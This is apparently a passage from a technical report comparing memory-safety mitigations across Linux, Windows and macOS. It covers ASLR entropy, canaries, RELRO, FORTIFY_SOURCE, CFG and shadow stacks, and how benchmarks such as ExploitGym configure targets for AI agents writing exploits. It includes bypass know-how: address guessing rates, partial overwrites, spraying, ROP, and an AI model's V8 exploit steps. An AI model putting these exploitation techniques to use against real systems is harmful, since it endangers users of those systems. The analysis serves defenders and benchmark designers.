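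The macOS numbers are surprisingly low. Apple's M1 uses 16 KB pages, which removes two bits of entropy compared with 4 KB pages, but Binosi and colleagues also found that many memory blocks could start only at intervals of 1 to 4 MB. They report 12.2 bits for the libraries in their discussion but 15.6 in their table, so that figure is somewhat uncertain. They did not measure iPhones. iOS shares much of its kernel with macOS and also uses 16 KB pages, so similarly modest figures are plausible, but the Mac numbers can't be taken as iPhone numbers. The measurements are also from a 2023 version of macOS, and Apple may have changed the layout since.

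### How long guessing takes

An attacker without a leaked address can guess the address. With n random bits, there are 2^n equally likely positions. If the layout stays the same between attempts, each failure rules out one position, so trying them in order takes about 2^(n−1) guesses on average. If the system picks a new layout after every failure, earlier failures rule nothing out, so each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^n and the average rises to 2^n guesses.

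Redrawing the addresses therefore only doubles the attacker's work. *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) made this point and concluded that defenders would gain far more from extra bits of entropy, since each one doubles the work again.

Binosi and colleagues assume 300 attempts a second. On ordinary hardware, they observed between 30 and 500 on one processor core. At 300, the averages are:

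| Random bits | Guesses, layout fixed | Time | Guesses, layout redrawn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 0.4 seconds | 256 | 0.9 seconds |
| 19 | 262,144 | 15 minutes | 524,288 | 29 minutes |
| 28 | 134 million | 5.2 days | 268 million | 10.4 days |
| 32 | 2.1 billion | 83 days | 4.3 billion | 166 days |

The speed of guessing matters as much as the number of random bits. If a service takes five seconds to recover from each crash and keeps the same memory layout, an attacker needs on average about 11 minutes to guess 8 bits and about 15 days to guess 19. Thompson recommends that systems stop restarting a program after a handful of crashes, which limits guessing more than any difference between the operating systems in the table.

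Binosi and colleagues also tested the arithmetic on a real bug, an old heap overflow in `sudo`, the Linux program that lets users run commands as the administrator. On a machine where the C library had 19 random bits, their exploit retried one guessed address after each crash. Over 500 runs it needed 555,765 attempts on average, close to the predicted 524,288, and took just under 33 minutes. With eight copies running in parallel, the first success came after about four minutes. These conditions are close to the best case for guessing, because the attack was local, the attacker could restart the program at will, and no administrator was watching.

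They recommend at least 24 bits for code, which they say would last more than a day, but at their own rate it would last about 15.5 hours (2^24 / 300 seconds). Their other recommendation, 30 bits or more, would last over a month.

### Why the nominal figure can mislead

The calculation above assumes that the attacker must guess a whole address, but sometimes changing part of one is enough. If a stored address already points into the right library, an overflow that reaches only its lowest bytes leaves the random upper part intact. The lowest 12 bits of a base address are always zero, so the lowest 12 bits of each function's address are the same on every run. An attacker who overwrites two bytes therefore has to guess only 4 of the 16 bits, and has a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

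Attackers can also improve their odds by filling many pages with copies of the same data, if the program lets them, because a guess that hits any copy works. In a 2023 attack on the Linux program loader, this gave each guess a 1 in 4,096 chance of success, which works out to about 14 seconds at 300 attempts a second. Neither trick requires low nominal entropy.

Address randomisation is also weaker when processes share a layout. When a Linux program forks, or copies itself, the copy has the same addresses as the original. Many network servers handle each connection in such a copy. If a wrong guess crashes the copy, the original makes another with the same layout, and the attacker can try the next possibility. Linux chooses a new layout at every launch, but that doesn't help here because the server has launched only once.

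Android starts every app by forking a process called Zygote, which loads most of the shared libraries when the phone boots. Binosi and colleagues therefore expect libraries to have the same addresses in different apps. If so, an attacker with a malicious app on the phone could use the addresses in that app's memory to work out much of the layout of another app, such as a messaging app. A remote attacker without such an app still faces the full entropy on the first guess.

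The same problem affects all Windows programs and libraries, because Windows chooses their addresses per boot. Thompson also observed that Windows 10 can keep a program's address for a while after its last running copy closes, whereas Windows 7 more readily chose a new one.

### The large-page problem on Linux

In *ASLRn't* (January 2024), Justin Miller, who writes as zolutal, described a loss of address randomness that had gone mostly unnoticed for over a year. While designing a competition puzzle, he found that too many bits of a library's address stayed constant. He then started a program 1,000 times and found that the lowest 21 bits of its C library's address were never set. For a smaller library, only the expected 12 bits were constant.

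The cause was a performance improvement in Linux 5.18. Processors can handle memory in pages of 2 MB (2^21 bytes) instead of the usual 4 KB (2^12 bytes), which saves time when a program uses a lot of memory. A 2 MB page must start at a multiple of 2 MB, so Linux began aligning every file of at least that size to such an address on several common filesystems. The C library on many distributions had recently grown past 2 MB, so the stricter alignment removed 9 of the 28 random bits in its address, leaving 19. In 32-bit programs, the address had only 8 random bits, so the C library loaded at the same address every time.

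The alignment didn't make the C library faster. Weimer (2024), in *ASLRn't is still alive and well on x86 kernels, despite CVE-2024-26621 patch*, points out that each of the library's separately loaded parts is smaller than 2 MB, so the kernel can't use a large page for any of them. The kernel still aligns the library because it checks only the total size.

A related patch in *mm* (van Riel, 2022) extended the alignment to large blocks of memory that don't come from a file. Baghdasaryan, a Google engineer, reported that the patch made an Android test fail, although the test required only 8 bits of entropy. Android's security team replied that 8 bits was "embarrassingly low" and unacceptable on 64-bit devices.

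Developers have since fixed most of the 32-bit problem. A January 2024 kernel patch, discussed in the thread *Limited/Broken functionality of ASLR for Libs >= 2MB*, turned the alignment off for 32-bit systems. In July 2024, Will Dormann found that the patch worked for 32-bit programs on a 64-bit kernel, but that purely 32-bit x86 kernels, which few people run today, still loaded a large C library at a constant address.

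On 64-bit systems, Ubuntu and Arch compensated by raising the number of random bits to 32. Alignment still removes 9 of these, leaving 23. At 300 guesses a second, an attacker would need about 8 hours to find the right address if the layout changed after every guess. The same change left 32-bit programs with 7 random bits (16 minus the 9 lost to alignment). A tester on Launchpad confirmed this by running a program 10,000 times and counting about 128 different addresses.

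The main Linux kernel briefly adopted a similar option, but Torvalds removed it in June 2024 in *Revert mm*. He argued that the 32-bit problem already had a better fix and that users compiling a kernel could not sensibly answer a question about random bits. He accepted that 64-bit kernels might also need to consider randomisation when aligning memory, but left that for later. A distribution with the kernel's default of 28 bits and the alignment in place would therefore still give a large C library 19 bits.

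Krause found a second cause of the same effect. For many years, the standard Linux linker marked 64-bit x86 programs as needing 2 MB alignment. This had no effect until Linux 5.10 and version 2.35 of glibc, the C library, began to act on the marking. Current linkers no longer add it, but older files still have it. On a 2024 test version of Debian, Krause found five affected programs in the main program directory, all of them obscure. More worryingly, he found affected files in the Linux packages of Slack and VMware Workstation. Updating the operating system doesn't fix these files, so the vendors have to rebuild them.

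Large pages remain attractive for speed. A patch proposed in April 2026, *elf* (Arif, 2026), would align large PIE programs as well as libraries, but not small ones that could not benefit. glibc's *ELF Tunables* describes an option, off by default, to align large libraries in the same way. If distributions adopt such changes, the main program could also lose up to 9 of its random bits on x86.

### Against a target with ASLR off

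A target with ASLR off has no random address bits, so the first guess is always right. On an Ubuntu desktop, the attacker would face about 28 bits or more for the program and 23 for a large C library. On a Windows 11 laptop, the figures would be 17 and 19. On a Mac, Binosi and colleagues measured 11.6 bits for the main program, which is about 3,000 positions, or about ten seconds of guessing at 300 attempts a second. Turning ASLR off therefore removes a much smaller obstacle to guessing on a Mac than on Linux.

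ExploitGym lets an AI agent attack repeatedly, so the agent could try to beat the protected setting by guessing addresses. At 300 attempts a second, it could make 2.16 million guesses in two hours. That would nearly always be enough against 19 bits of entropy, but would succeed less than 1% of the time against 28. If resetting the target took one second per attempt, the agent would get 7,200 guesses and would fail against even 19 bits in about 99 runs out of 100. Whether guessing works therefore depends on the kernel version and the reset time, and the ASLR switch controls neither.

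The larger difference is in the kind of work the attacker has to do. Against 28 bits of entropy, a serious attacker looks for a way to leak an address, which may require a second bug or a more inventive use of the first one. With ASLR off, the agent can read the addresses from its own copy of the target and write them directly into the exploit. Real systems occasionally have fixed addresses too. The main program of a tool built without PIE has zero bits of entropy even on a fully updated machine, and so do many programs in router firmware. But most programs on a current desktop or phone are PIE, so an attacker has to find their addresses first.

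## Stack canaries, read-only relocation tables and other build flags on Linux

An attacker who knows which address to jump to still needs somewhere to write it. A stack canary protects the return address on the stack, and RELRO protects the table of library addresses. Both depend on flags that a program's builder passes to the compiler and linker. ExploitGym has a switch for canaries but not for RELRO.

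### How a canary works

When a program starts, the C library picks a random value as its canary. In glibc on 64-bit Linux, the canary is eight bytes long, and one byte is always zero, which leaves 56 random bits. Many text-copying functions stop at a zero byte, so an overflow made of text cannot reproduce the canary even if the attacker knows it.

Each protected function begins by copying the canary onto the stack, between its local buffers and its return address. Before returning, it compares the copy with the original. If they differ, the function calls a C library routine that prints "stack smashing detected" and aborts the program. A 200-byte caption would therefore crash the hypothetical photo viewer before the function could jump to the overwritten return address.

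At the 300 attempts a second assumed earlier, guessing a 56-bit canary that changes after every failure would take about 7.6 million years on average. Attackers instead look for a bug that reveals the canary, or one that lets them write past it without overwriting it. Servers that fork are weaker here too, because every copy of the process has the same canary.

### Which functions get a canary

The check takes a little time, so compilers offer three levels of coverage.

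| Flag | Functions that get a canary |
|---|---|
| `-fstack-protector` | Those with a local character array of at least 8 bytes, or with stack memory whose size varies at run time |
| `-fstack-protector-strong` | Those with any local array, or with a local variable whose address the code uses |
| `-fstack-protector-all` | Every function |

The function holding the viewer's 64-byte caption buffer gets a canary at every level. If another function in the viewer read a colour table into a local array of integers, the plain flag would leave that function without a canary because the array doesn't hold characters, but the strong flag would cover it. AlmaLinux's *redhat-rpm-config/buildflags.md* (2024), the build documentation of a free counterpart to Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), explains the reasoning: if the code never takes a variable's address, faulty pointer arithmetic on that variable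 can't cause an overflow.

Distributions moved to the strong flag (`-fstack-protector-strong`) about a decade ago. Ubuntu enabled the plain flag (`-fstack-protector`) in 6.10. In 10.10 it lowered the minimum array size that triggers protection from 8 bytes to 4, and in 14.10 it switched to the strong flag, according to Ubuntu Wiki's *CompilerFlags*. Debian's manual page *dpkg-buildflags(1)* lists no significant performance penalty for the strong flag compared with the plain one.

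Wang and colleagues list the plain `-fstack-protector` flag for ExploitGym's userspace programs. If they used exactly that flag, some functions in their protected targets lack a canary that the same functions would have in a distribution's package. But they may have used the flag's name as shorthand for canaries in general.

In the unprotected setting, leaving out the flag removes canaries only if the compiler doesn't add them by default. Ubuntu's GCC adds them unless the builder passes `-fno-stack-protector`. OSS-Fuzz, the source of most of these programs, normally uses Clang, whose upstream version doesn't add them by default. ExploitGym's unprotected programs therefore probably had no canaries, as Wang and colleagues intended.

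### Lazy binding and the global offset table

The photo viewer calls functions in the C library, which loads at a new address each time the viewer runs, so the compiler can't write the functions' addresses into the viewer's code. Instead, the code reads them from the global offset table (GOT), an array in the viewer's memory with an entry for each library function it uses.

With lazy binding, each entry at first leads to a routine in the loader. The first time the viewer calls `memcpy`, this routine finds the function in the C library, writes its address into the table and passes the call on. Later calls go straight to `memcpy`. This saves time at start-up because the loader never looks up functions that the viewer doesn't call. But the loader may need to write to the table at any moment, so the table stays writable and open to attack as long as the program runs.

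### What partial and full RELRO lock

The linker flag `-z relro` enables partial RELRO. The linker groups the data that the loader changes only at start-up, and the loader makes this data read-only before the program's own code runs. The data includes constant tables of function pointers, such as those C++ uses for virtual functions, and the part of the GOT that holds the addresses of variables. The GOT entries for lazily bound functions, which an attacker would most like to change, stay writable.

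Full RELRO adds `-z now`, which turns lazy binding off. The loader looks up every function before the program starts and can then make the whole table read-only.

Full RELRO makes programs start more slowly. A short command is delayed on every run, but a server that runs for months is delayed only once, so Ubuntu Wiki lists long-running daemons as good candidates. Some programs also need lazy binding to work. AlmaLinux gives the example of plugins that load other plugins to supply missing functions. A packager can restore lazy binding for just those files and keep full RELRO for the rest.

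Even full RELRO leaves many function pointers writable, including those in the program's own variables or on the heap. The function table of a C++ class is read-only, but each object contains a writable pointer to that table. glibc also keeps some function pointers, which it obfuscates. Ubuntu Wiki's *Features* explains that an attacker who overwrites one without knowing the secret can't choose where it will point. RELRO also applies to one file at a time, so a program with full RELRO may load a library with only partial RELRO, whose relocation table is still a possible target.

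RELRO does not prevent an attacker from reading the global offset table (GOT). In the V8 exploit that Wang and colleagues describe, GPT-5.4 read a GOT entry to locate the C library, then took control through a forged object on the heap. Full RELRO would not have prevented either step.

### FORTIFY_SOURCE and stack-clash protection

The `_FORTIFY_SOURCE` setting adds length checks to common C library functions. If the viewer copies the caption with `memcpy`, the compiler can determine that the buffer holds 64 bytes and substitute a version of `memcpy` that checks the length. If the caption is 200 bytes long, the program aborts before it overwrites anything, earlier than a canary would act. The setting also blocks a `printf` directive that writes to memory, unless the format string is in read-only memory.

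Level 2 works only if the compiler can determine the buffer's size at build time. Level 3 also handles sizes calculated at run time, such as the size of a heap buffer whose length comes from the image file, so it can catch some heap overflows that canaries miss. Fedora Project's *Add _FORTIFY_SOURCE=3 to distribution build flags* reports that level 3 improved coverage of Fedora's packages by more than 2.4 times on average. Neither level checks hand-written copying loops, and both require compiler optimisation.

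The system leaves an inaccessible guard page next to the stack, so a program crashes if its stack grows too far. A function that reserves a very large block at once can jump over the guard page and use memory that belongs to something else. The `-fstack-clash-protection` flag prevents this by making the function touch every page as it reserves the block, so it hits the guard page and crashes.

### What the distributions ship

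The table shows the flags for packages on 64-bit x86. Its last column shows what users get when they run the distribution's GCC themselves without extra flags.

| Distribution and date of settings | Canary | RELRO | FORTIFY_SOURCE | Stack-clash protection | User's own GCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian, August 2026 | Strong | Partial | 2 | On | PIE only |
| Ubuntu 24.04 to 26.04 | Strong | Full | 3 | On | Same protections |
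| Fedora, since 2023 | Strong | Full | 3 | On | None of these |
| RHEL 10 family, September 2024 | Strong | Full | 3 | On | None of these |
| Arch, since 2024 | Strong | Full | 3 | On | PIE, probably canaries |
| Alpine, since 2023 | Strong | Full | 2 | On | Not stated |

Several entries rest on indirect evidence. The Alpine row, the Arch row's FORTIFY_SOURCE level and several of Fedora's dates come from *Default compiler hardening flags used to build packages for Linux distributions*, a community table that links to distributions' own documents and code changes. Arch's package settings from 2021, in Arch Linux's *sync makepkg.conf with the pacman package*, include stack-clash protection and both RELRO flags but no canary flag. The community table dates Arch's strong canaries to 2014, so the compiler probably adds them by default. In *Changing compilation flags*, McRae (2016) told Arch's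 developers about Arch's plan to make PIE a compiler default in the same way.

Older enterprise systems are still in use and have slightly weaker settings. In *FORTIFY_SOURCE and other memory-protection related compilation flags*, a Rocky Linux user posted build flags from rebuilds of RHEL 8 and 9, and these include FORTIFY_SOURCE at level 2.

Debian doesn't ship full RELRO by default. *dpkg-buildflags(1)*, taken from the project's repository in August 2026, lists `relro` as enabled and `bindnow`, the option that adds `-z now`, as "Disabled by default". According to the Debian Wiki, `-z now` can cause problems. The community table marks Debian "yes", but it puts both linker flags in a single row, so the manual is better evidence. The manual also states that partial RELRO prevents GOT overwrites, but this is true only of the entries the loader has locked.

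Individual Debian packages can have stronger protection than the distribution's default. The Debian Wiki recommends `-z now` for programs that handle untrusted data or run with elevated privileges, and a maintainer can turn it on with one line. Image files from the internet are untrusted data, so a careful maintainer would give the photo viewer full RELRO. But Debian leaves that choice to each maintainer, so you can't tell from the default whether a particular program has full RELRO.

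It is less certain whether Ubuntu's compiler adds `-z now` by default on Arm. For every release from 22.04 to 26.04, a table on the Ubuntu Wiki lists the flag as a compiler default on 64-bit x86 and two server architectures, and only for selected packages on the others. The table has the same entry for PIE, but the text below it gives 17.10 as the release that enabled PIE on all architectures, so the `-z now` entry may also be out of date.

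### Packages and the user's own compiler

Ubuntu builds its hardening flags into the compiler's defaults, while Debian, Fedora and RHEL set most of theirs in the tools that build packages. Someone who compiles the viewer's source code with plain `gcc` gets canaries and full RELRO on Ubuntu, but neither on Fedora. Even on Ubuntu, FORTIFY_SOURCE is missing if they compile without optimisation. Red Hat's *Options for hardening code with the GCC* recommends a minimum set of flags for developers to add themselves: strong canaries, both RELRO flags, stack-clash protection and FORTIFY_SOURCE at level 3, with PIE for programs.

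GCC 14 added a single option, `-fhardened`, that turns on all of these and a few other measures. Polacek (2024), in *Consider using -fhardened for GCC*, suggested that Fedora adopt it for its packages, and the request was still open in June 2026. Wolfi, Chainguard's distribution for container images, already uses the option, according to the community table.

Container images often mix the two cases. The Debian packages in a Debian-based image are built with Debian's package flags. If the image's author compiled the main application from source inside it, that application has only the protections the compiler adds by default, unless the build script requested more. The base image's name is therefore a poor guide to the protections on the main application, which is the program most exposed to attackers.

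### Packages that miss the defaults

A distribution's hardening flags don't reach every package. Kees Cook, a Linux developer, compared the Ubuntu and Debian archives in codeblog (2014). He counted source packages that produced at least one compiled file with RELRO, because nearly any package built with hardening flags has such a file. The share was 91.5% for Ubuntu and 55.2% for Debian.

Canaries and FORTIFY_SOURCE are harder to count. A small program may have no function that qualifies for a canary, so a file without canaries may still have been compiled with the flag. Any survey that reports the share of files with canaries therefore understates the share compiled with the flag.

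A later study covered every package in several releases of Debian, Ubuntu, CentOS, RHEL and openSUSE. The excerpt in Firmware Security's *Comparing Linux distribution's hardening schemes* (2019) reports that even canaries and position-independent code were not universal. The newest release examined was Ubuntu 18.04, and several others were already old, so the findings describe older systems better than a machine installed in 2026.

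The best recent evidence is about Debian on Arm. In mid-2025, Rocca searched Debian's packages for a marker that one of the default Arm flags leaves in compiled files (*Packages Not Using The Default Build Flags*). About 24,000 of Debian's 71,000 binary packages contain compiled files. Most had the marker, but about 600 source packages lacked it even though their compilers supported the feature. One source package can produce several binary packages, so dividing 600 by 24,000 would not give a failure rate. Rocca also counted a package as compliant if just one of its files had the marker, so the 600 excludes some partly unprotected packages.

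Rocca traced the problem to four causes. Some projects have hand-written build files that overwrite Debian's compiler flags with their own. Others misconfigure standard build tools, with the same result. Some very old Debian packaging scripts never request the default flags, and in other packaging scripts the maintainer replaces the defaults, sometimes while trying to add to them.

A package that loses the Arm flag this way has probably lost its canaries too, because Debian passes both flags to the compiler in the same variables. FORTIFY_SOURCE and RELRO may remain if the build file overrides only the compiler flags, since Debian passes each of them in a separate variable. On Ubuntu, the same faulty build file would usually remove fewer protections, because the compiler adds most of them whatever the build file contains. This difference may also account for much of the gap that Cook found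 in 2014.

The defaults in the table are well documented, but there seems to be no recent public count of how many programs have canaries, full RELRO and FORTIFY_SOURCE, either in a current distribution or in popular container images.

### Test targets beside a stock package

ExploitGym's unprotected userspace programs have fewer protections than stock packages from any of the six distributions, all of which use strong canaries. They are closer to a program that a Fedora user compiled by hand without extra flags, although Fedora would still randomise the addresses of that program's libraries and stack. The programs in the protected runs are closer to stock packages, but if they were built with the plain canary flag, they still lack canaries in functions that only the strong flag covers.

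Wang and colleagues do not mention RELRO, FORTIFY_SOURCE or stack-clash protection. Common Linux linkers apply partial RELRO by default, so the ExploitGym programs probably have the same RELRO level as Debian's default and a lower one than the defaults of Ubuntu, Fedora, RHEL and Arch. FORTIFY_SOURCE was probably off, since upstream compilers don't enable it by default. Its absence would matter for bugs like the viewer's, where a stock package might abort at the faulty copy and prevent the exploit.

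ExploitBench uses V8's default release build, which has canaries on, and OpenAI's newer test includes Google's official Chrome releases. The community table lists Chrome as having both RELRO flags and FORTIFY_SOURCE at level 3, so the official browser exceeds Debian's package defaults for RELRO and FORTIFY_SOURCE. V8's shell may too, if it inherits Chrome's settings. A capture-the-flag puzzle also exceeds Debian's RELRO default if it is built with full RELRO.

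By contrast, the expected solution to the SEED Labs buffer overflow overwrites a return address, which implies that stack canaries were off as well as NX.

The AddressSanitizer builds in Anthropic's Firefox test catch many errors that no flag in the table would, but they are not representative of stock packages. *dpkg-buildflags(1)* warns packagers against using sanitizers in production, because they can make correct programs less reliable and reduce security.

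## Control-flow checks on Windows and Linux computers

Full RELRO leaves many function pointers writable, and a canary protects a return address only against an overflow that must overwrite the canary to reach it. Control-flow checks act later in an attack, testing an address when the program is about to use it because the attacker may already have changed it. Windows and Linux PCs use the same processors, but at the end of 2026 many Windows programs run with such checks and ordinary Linux programs very rarely do.

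### Calls and returns

Most function calls have a fixed destination in the program's code, which an attacker can't normally change. In an indirect call, the program reads the destination from memory. For example, the hypothetical photo viewer might keep a pointer to the decoder for the current image format and call whatever function the pointer leads to. A return is also indirect, because the processor takes the address from the stack. In *Out Of Control*, a talk on the Windows kernel, McGarr (2025) uses the customary terms "forward edges" for the calls and jumps in a program's control flow and "backward edges" for the returns.

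Return-oriented programming (ROP) became the usual way to reuse existing code once NX had ruled out injected code. The attacker searches the program and its libraries for gadgets, which are short runs of instructions ending in a return, and writes a list of their addresses onto the stack. Each gadget does a small job, such as loading a value into a register, and its return starts the next one. Google (2021) notes that a gadget can begin in the middle of a legitimate instruction, so a program contains many gadgets that its developers never wrote.

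Checking calls but not returns has not worked well. Control Flow Guard (CFG) checked indirect calls, so attackers corrupted return addresses instead, according to McGarr. Microsoft then tried to check returns in software with Return Flow Guard, but abandoned it after its own attack specialists found problems. Processors with shadow stacks later made it possible to check returns in hardware.

### Control Flow Guard step by step

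If the developer builds the viewer with the CFG option `/guard:cf`, the compiler finds every function whose address the code uses as a value, since a legitimate indirect call can only go to one of these. Microsoft's *PE metadata* describes the sorted list of valid call targets that this produces inside the program file. The compiler also inserts a check before each indirect call.

When the viewer starts, the Windows loader reads the list and marks the valid targets in a bitmap of the process's address space, as Rust's *control-flow-guard* explains. The kernel keeps the bitmap read-only, so an attacker who can write to the viewer's ordinary memory can't add an entry. Before the viewer calls its decoder, the inserted check looks up the destination in the bitmap. If the destination isn't marked as valid, Windows closes the viewer.

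A 64-bit Windows process has 128 TB of address space, which CFG divides into 16-byte slots because compilers normally start functions at addresses that are multiples of 16. That gives 2^47 / 2^4 = 2^43 slots. The bitmap has two bits for each slot, so it takes up 2 TB of address space, though Windows can avoid using that much physical memory. McGarr explains that one bit would be enough if every function began at the start of a slot. The second bit lets the bitmap record functions that begin elsewhere and targets that Windows has explicitly ruled out.

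CFG is coarse because it checks only that the destination is on the list. An attacker who changes the viewer's decoder pointer can't point it at a gadget in the middle of a function, but can point it at any listed function in the viewer or its libraries, including functions unrelated to images. McGarr points out that CFG also doesn't check indirect calls through the import address table, the Windows counterpart of the global offset table, and that attackers have exploited this.

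Microsoft designed a successor, eXtended Flow Guard (XFG), to narrow the choice of functions an indirect call can reach. The compiler gives each function a hash of its parameter and result types, and each indirect call also checks that hash. The decoder pointer could then lead only to functions of the same type as a decoder. According to McGarr, Microsoft never extended XFG to all of its code, either in programs or in the kernel, and has since deprecated it. Windows 11 therefore still relies on the coarse check.

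### Shadow stacks

A shadow stack protects function returns. When the viewer calls a function, the processor writes the return address to both the ordinary stack and the shadow stack. If the two copies differ when the function returns, the processor raises a fault, and Windows normally ends the process.

Unlike a canary, the shadow-stack check doesn't depend on a secret, so reading all of the viewer's memory doesn't help an attacker get past it. The check also works whether the attacker changed the return address through an overflow or by writing to it directly. It stops a ROP chain early. In an example from Google, the attacker corrupts a function pointer and the first jump to a gadget succeeds, but the processor stops the gadget's own return because it has no matching entry on the shadow stack.

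An attacker can avoid changing any return address by replacing an object so that the program calls a different, complete function. That function returns to its proper caller, so both copies of the return address match. In Google's example, the attacker uses such a call to make Chrome start later renderer processes without their sandbox. This is harder than ROP because most functions are of no use to an attacker.

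Exception handling offers another way around the check, because Windows lets a program restore a saved set of registers, including the address of the next instruction. An attacker who corrupts the saved copy could redirect the program without using a return instruction. Windows therefore also checks that the saved address appears on the shadow stack or in a table of permitted addresses, which the compiler creates with a separate option, `/guard:ehcont`. If a program file has no such table, Windows lets the operation proceed, so older libraries keep working but have weaker protection.

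### Indirect branch tracking

Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) includes both shadow stacks and indirect branch tracking (IBT), which checks indirect calls and jumps. The compiler puts a marker instruction called ENDBR at each place where an indirect call or jump may land, and the processor faults if the next instruction after such a call or jump is not a marker. IBT needs neither a bitmap nor an inserted check before the call.

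IBT is about as coarse as CFG, since it allows an indirect jump or call to land on any marked place. Its security also depends on having few markers, as Florian Weimer, a developer of the C library glibc, pointed out while reviewing a kernel patch in June 2026.

Windows doesn't use IBT. *How to enable Intel CET* (h3xduck, 2025) attributes this to Microsoft's decision to keep CFG, which does a similar job. A Windows program can therefore have CFG for calls and a shadow stack for returns, whereas Linux relies on CET for both.

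### Which processors qualify

Microsoft says that Intel's 11th-generation Core mobile processors, AMD's Zen 3 processors and newer models from both companies have shadow stacks. The first of these chips went on sale in 2020. Windows 11 officially supports Intel processors back to the eighth generation, so some supported PCs don't have shadow stacks.

IBT is less widespread. Larabel's *Intel CET Indirect Branch Tracking Submitted For Linux 5.18* (2022) dates it to Tiger Lake, Intel's 11th-generation mobile processors. In September 2025, a Debian user with a fairly recent AMD 8745H reported that the processor supported shadow stacks but not IBT.

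Older processors can still run CET-compatible programs. On Windows, a program requests a shadow stack through one bit in its file header. Windows ignores the bit if the processor doesn't support shadow stacks (Pulapaka, 2020, *Understanding Hardware-enforced Stack Protection*).

### Programs and browsers on Windows 11

Windows 11's Exploit Protection settings turn on DEP, CFG, and checks on exception handlers and heap integrity by default. CFG helps only programs compiled for it, and Microsoft's compiler leaves `/guard:cf` off unless the developer selects it. If a program combines code that has CFG with older libraries that lack it, indirect calls in those libraries go unchecked.

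Lin (2021) explains in *Developer Guidance for Hardware-enforced Stack Protection* that developers opt a program in to shadow stacks with the linker option `/CETCOMPAT`, which sets a bit in the file header and usually requires no code changes. Windows 10 gained the feature for programs in late 2020, through an update to versions 20H1 and 20H2. At the time of the guidance, it worked only for 64-bit programs and not inside virtual machines.

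The guidance also states that Microsoft compiled all of Windows' own 64-bit DLLs (shared libraries) with the marking. However, a system process has a shadow stack only if its main program requests one. The marking on a library only determines how strictly Windows treats bad returns in that library. For a particular PC, an optional column in Task Manager shows which processes have a shadow stack and in which mode, and is more reliable than any general list.

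In compatibility mode, the default, a mismatch ends the process only if it occurs in a module (a program file or library) with the marking. Otherwise the processor still faults, but the kernel handles the fault and lets the program continue, which slows the program somewhat. In strict mode, every mismatch ends the process, including those in unmarked libraries and in code the program generated while running. According to Microsoft's *PROCESS_MITIGATION_USER_SHADOW_STACK_POLICY structure (winnt.h)*, a running process can move from compatibility mode to strict mode but not back, and can't turn the protection off through the same call. The process can also block any library that lacks the marking from loading.

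Microsoft recommended compatibility mode because other companies' software often loads its own libraries into a program. Some older security products, for example, intercept system functions by pushing an address onto the stack and returning to it, which looks like an attack. An attacker could therefore still run a chain of gadgets in an unmarked library in the photo viewer's process, even though Task Manager lists the process as protected.

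Browsers adopted shadow stacks early, but left out the process that handles web pages. Google enabled them for most Chrome processes on Windows with version 90 in 2021. It excluded the renderer, where the JavaScript engine V8 runs, because V8 could use memory that was both writable and executable. An attacker there could change V8's generated code directly, without ROP. Early builds of Edge 90 used shadow stacks in compatibility mode for the main browser process and a few others outside the sandbox.

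The main browser process was a sensible place to start because it has the user's full permissions, and an attacker who has taken over a renderer usually attacks it next. Windows processes share library addresses, so an attacker in the renderer also knows where to find gadgets in the browser process. Chrome got shadow stacks before CFG, which Google was still working to add in May 2021.

These browser settings are more than five years old, and both companies may have extended them since. Chrome's internal page `chrome://sandbox` lists any process that has opted out of shadow stacks, so it is a better guide to a current installation than the 2021 announcement.

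### The Windows kernel

Microsoft's *Kernel Mode Hardware-enforced Stack Protection* states that the kernel's own shadow stacks are off by default. The owner can turn them on in the Windows Security app if the PC has a suitable processor and Windows 11 version 22H2 or later. Aulnette and Jullian (2025) found the same default on Windows 11 24H2, even on hardware that met the requirements, and thought compatibility was probably the reason. Some drivers deliberately change return addresses, often to hide how their code works, which would crash the computer if the protection were on. Windows avoids such crashes by blocking drivers known to be incompatible, and it won't enable the protection while one is installed.

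The feature also requires virtualisation-based security. An attacker who can write anywhere in kernel memory could otherwise change the shadow stack or the CFG bitmap before using a corrupted address, because nothing in an ordinary system runs with more privilege than the kernel. Windows solves this by running a hypervisor, a small layer of software, beneath the kernel to enforce which kernel memory is read-only. A related feature, called memory integrity in Windows Security, uses the hypervisor to keep unapproved code out of the kernel. Microsoft turns on both virtualisation-based security and memory integrity by default in new installations of Windows 11 on PCs that meet the requirements.

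Kernel CFG is fully active when memory integrity is on. When memory integrity is off, the kernel checks only that an indirect call doesn't lead into a user program's memory. The kernel on a new Windows 11 laptop typically checks indirect calls but not returns, while the kernel on a PC with memory integrity off checks neither fully.

### Linux has the feature but leaves it off

Linux has supported shadow stacks for programs since kernel 6.6, released in October 2023, but glibc leaves them off by default. Lu (2024) explained in *x86/cet*, the commit that set this default, that developers had not properly tested every program and library marked as compatible, and that some would crash or misbehave.

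That default still held in the summer of 2026. Fedora's *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* (2026), a plan to turn the protection on across the distribution, included a patch to reverse glibc's default, which would have been unnecessary if glibc's developers had already changed it. Fedora proposed the plan for release 45, but on 28 July 2026 its steering committee approved it by eight votes to none and moved it to Fedora 46, which would normally come out in spring 2027.

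The committee's discussion in the ticket *Change* (amoloney, 2026) shows why Linux distributions have been slow to enable a feature that barely slows programs. Several members at first opposed the plan because they worried about Nvidia's graphics drivers, add-ons for the encryption library OpenSSL, and packages that users install from Python's public repository. Fedora doesn't build any of these, so it can't simply recompile them. One member expected users to say that Fedora was broken. The approval requires fixes for the Nvidia drivers and Python packages before Fedora 46's deadline.

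Rust was a less obvious obstacle because its compiler did not yet mark programs as compatible with shadow stacks. Much of the GNOME desktop, the package manager and many media programs load at least one library written in Rust. The plan's developers tested a modified compiler on more than 3,500 Rust packages. About 30 failed to build, none because of shadow stacks.

Other distributions are no closer. In *Re*, a message to Debian's developers, Jover (2025) acknowledged that Debian 13 did not have the full CET support stated in its release notes, and asked for glibc to enable CET in a permissive mode. Alpine uses musl instead of glibc, and Moeini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] x86_64*, was still proposing shadow-stack support for musl in September 2026. Programs in Alpine-based containers therefore don't have it either.

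### What "built with CET" means on Linux

Fedora has compiled its packages with CET support since 2018. Each program therefore contains ENDBR instructions at possible destinations of indirect branches, and a note declaring it compatible with shadow stacks and IBT. A stock Fedora 45 machine has most of what shadow stacks require, but it does not check its programs' returns.

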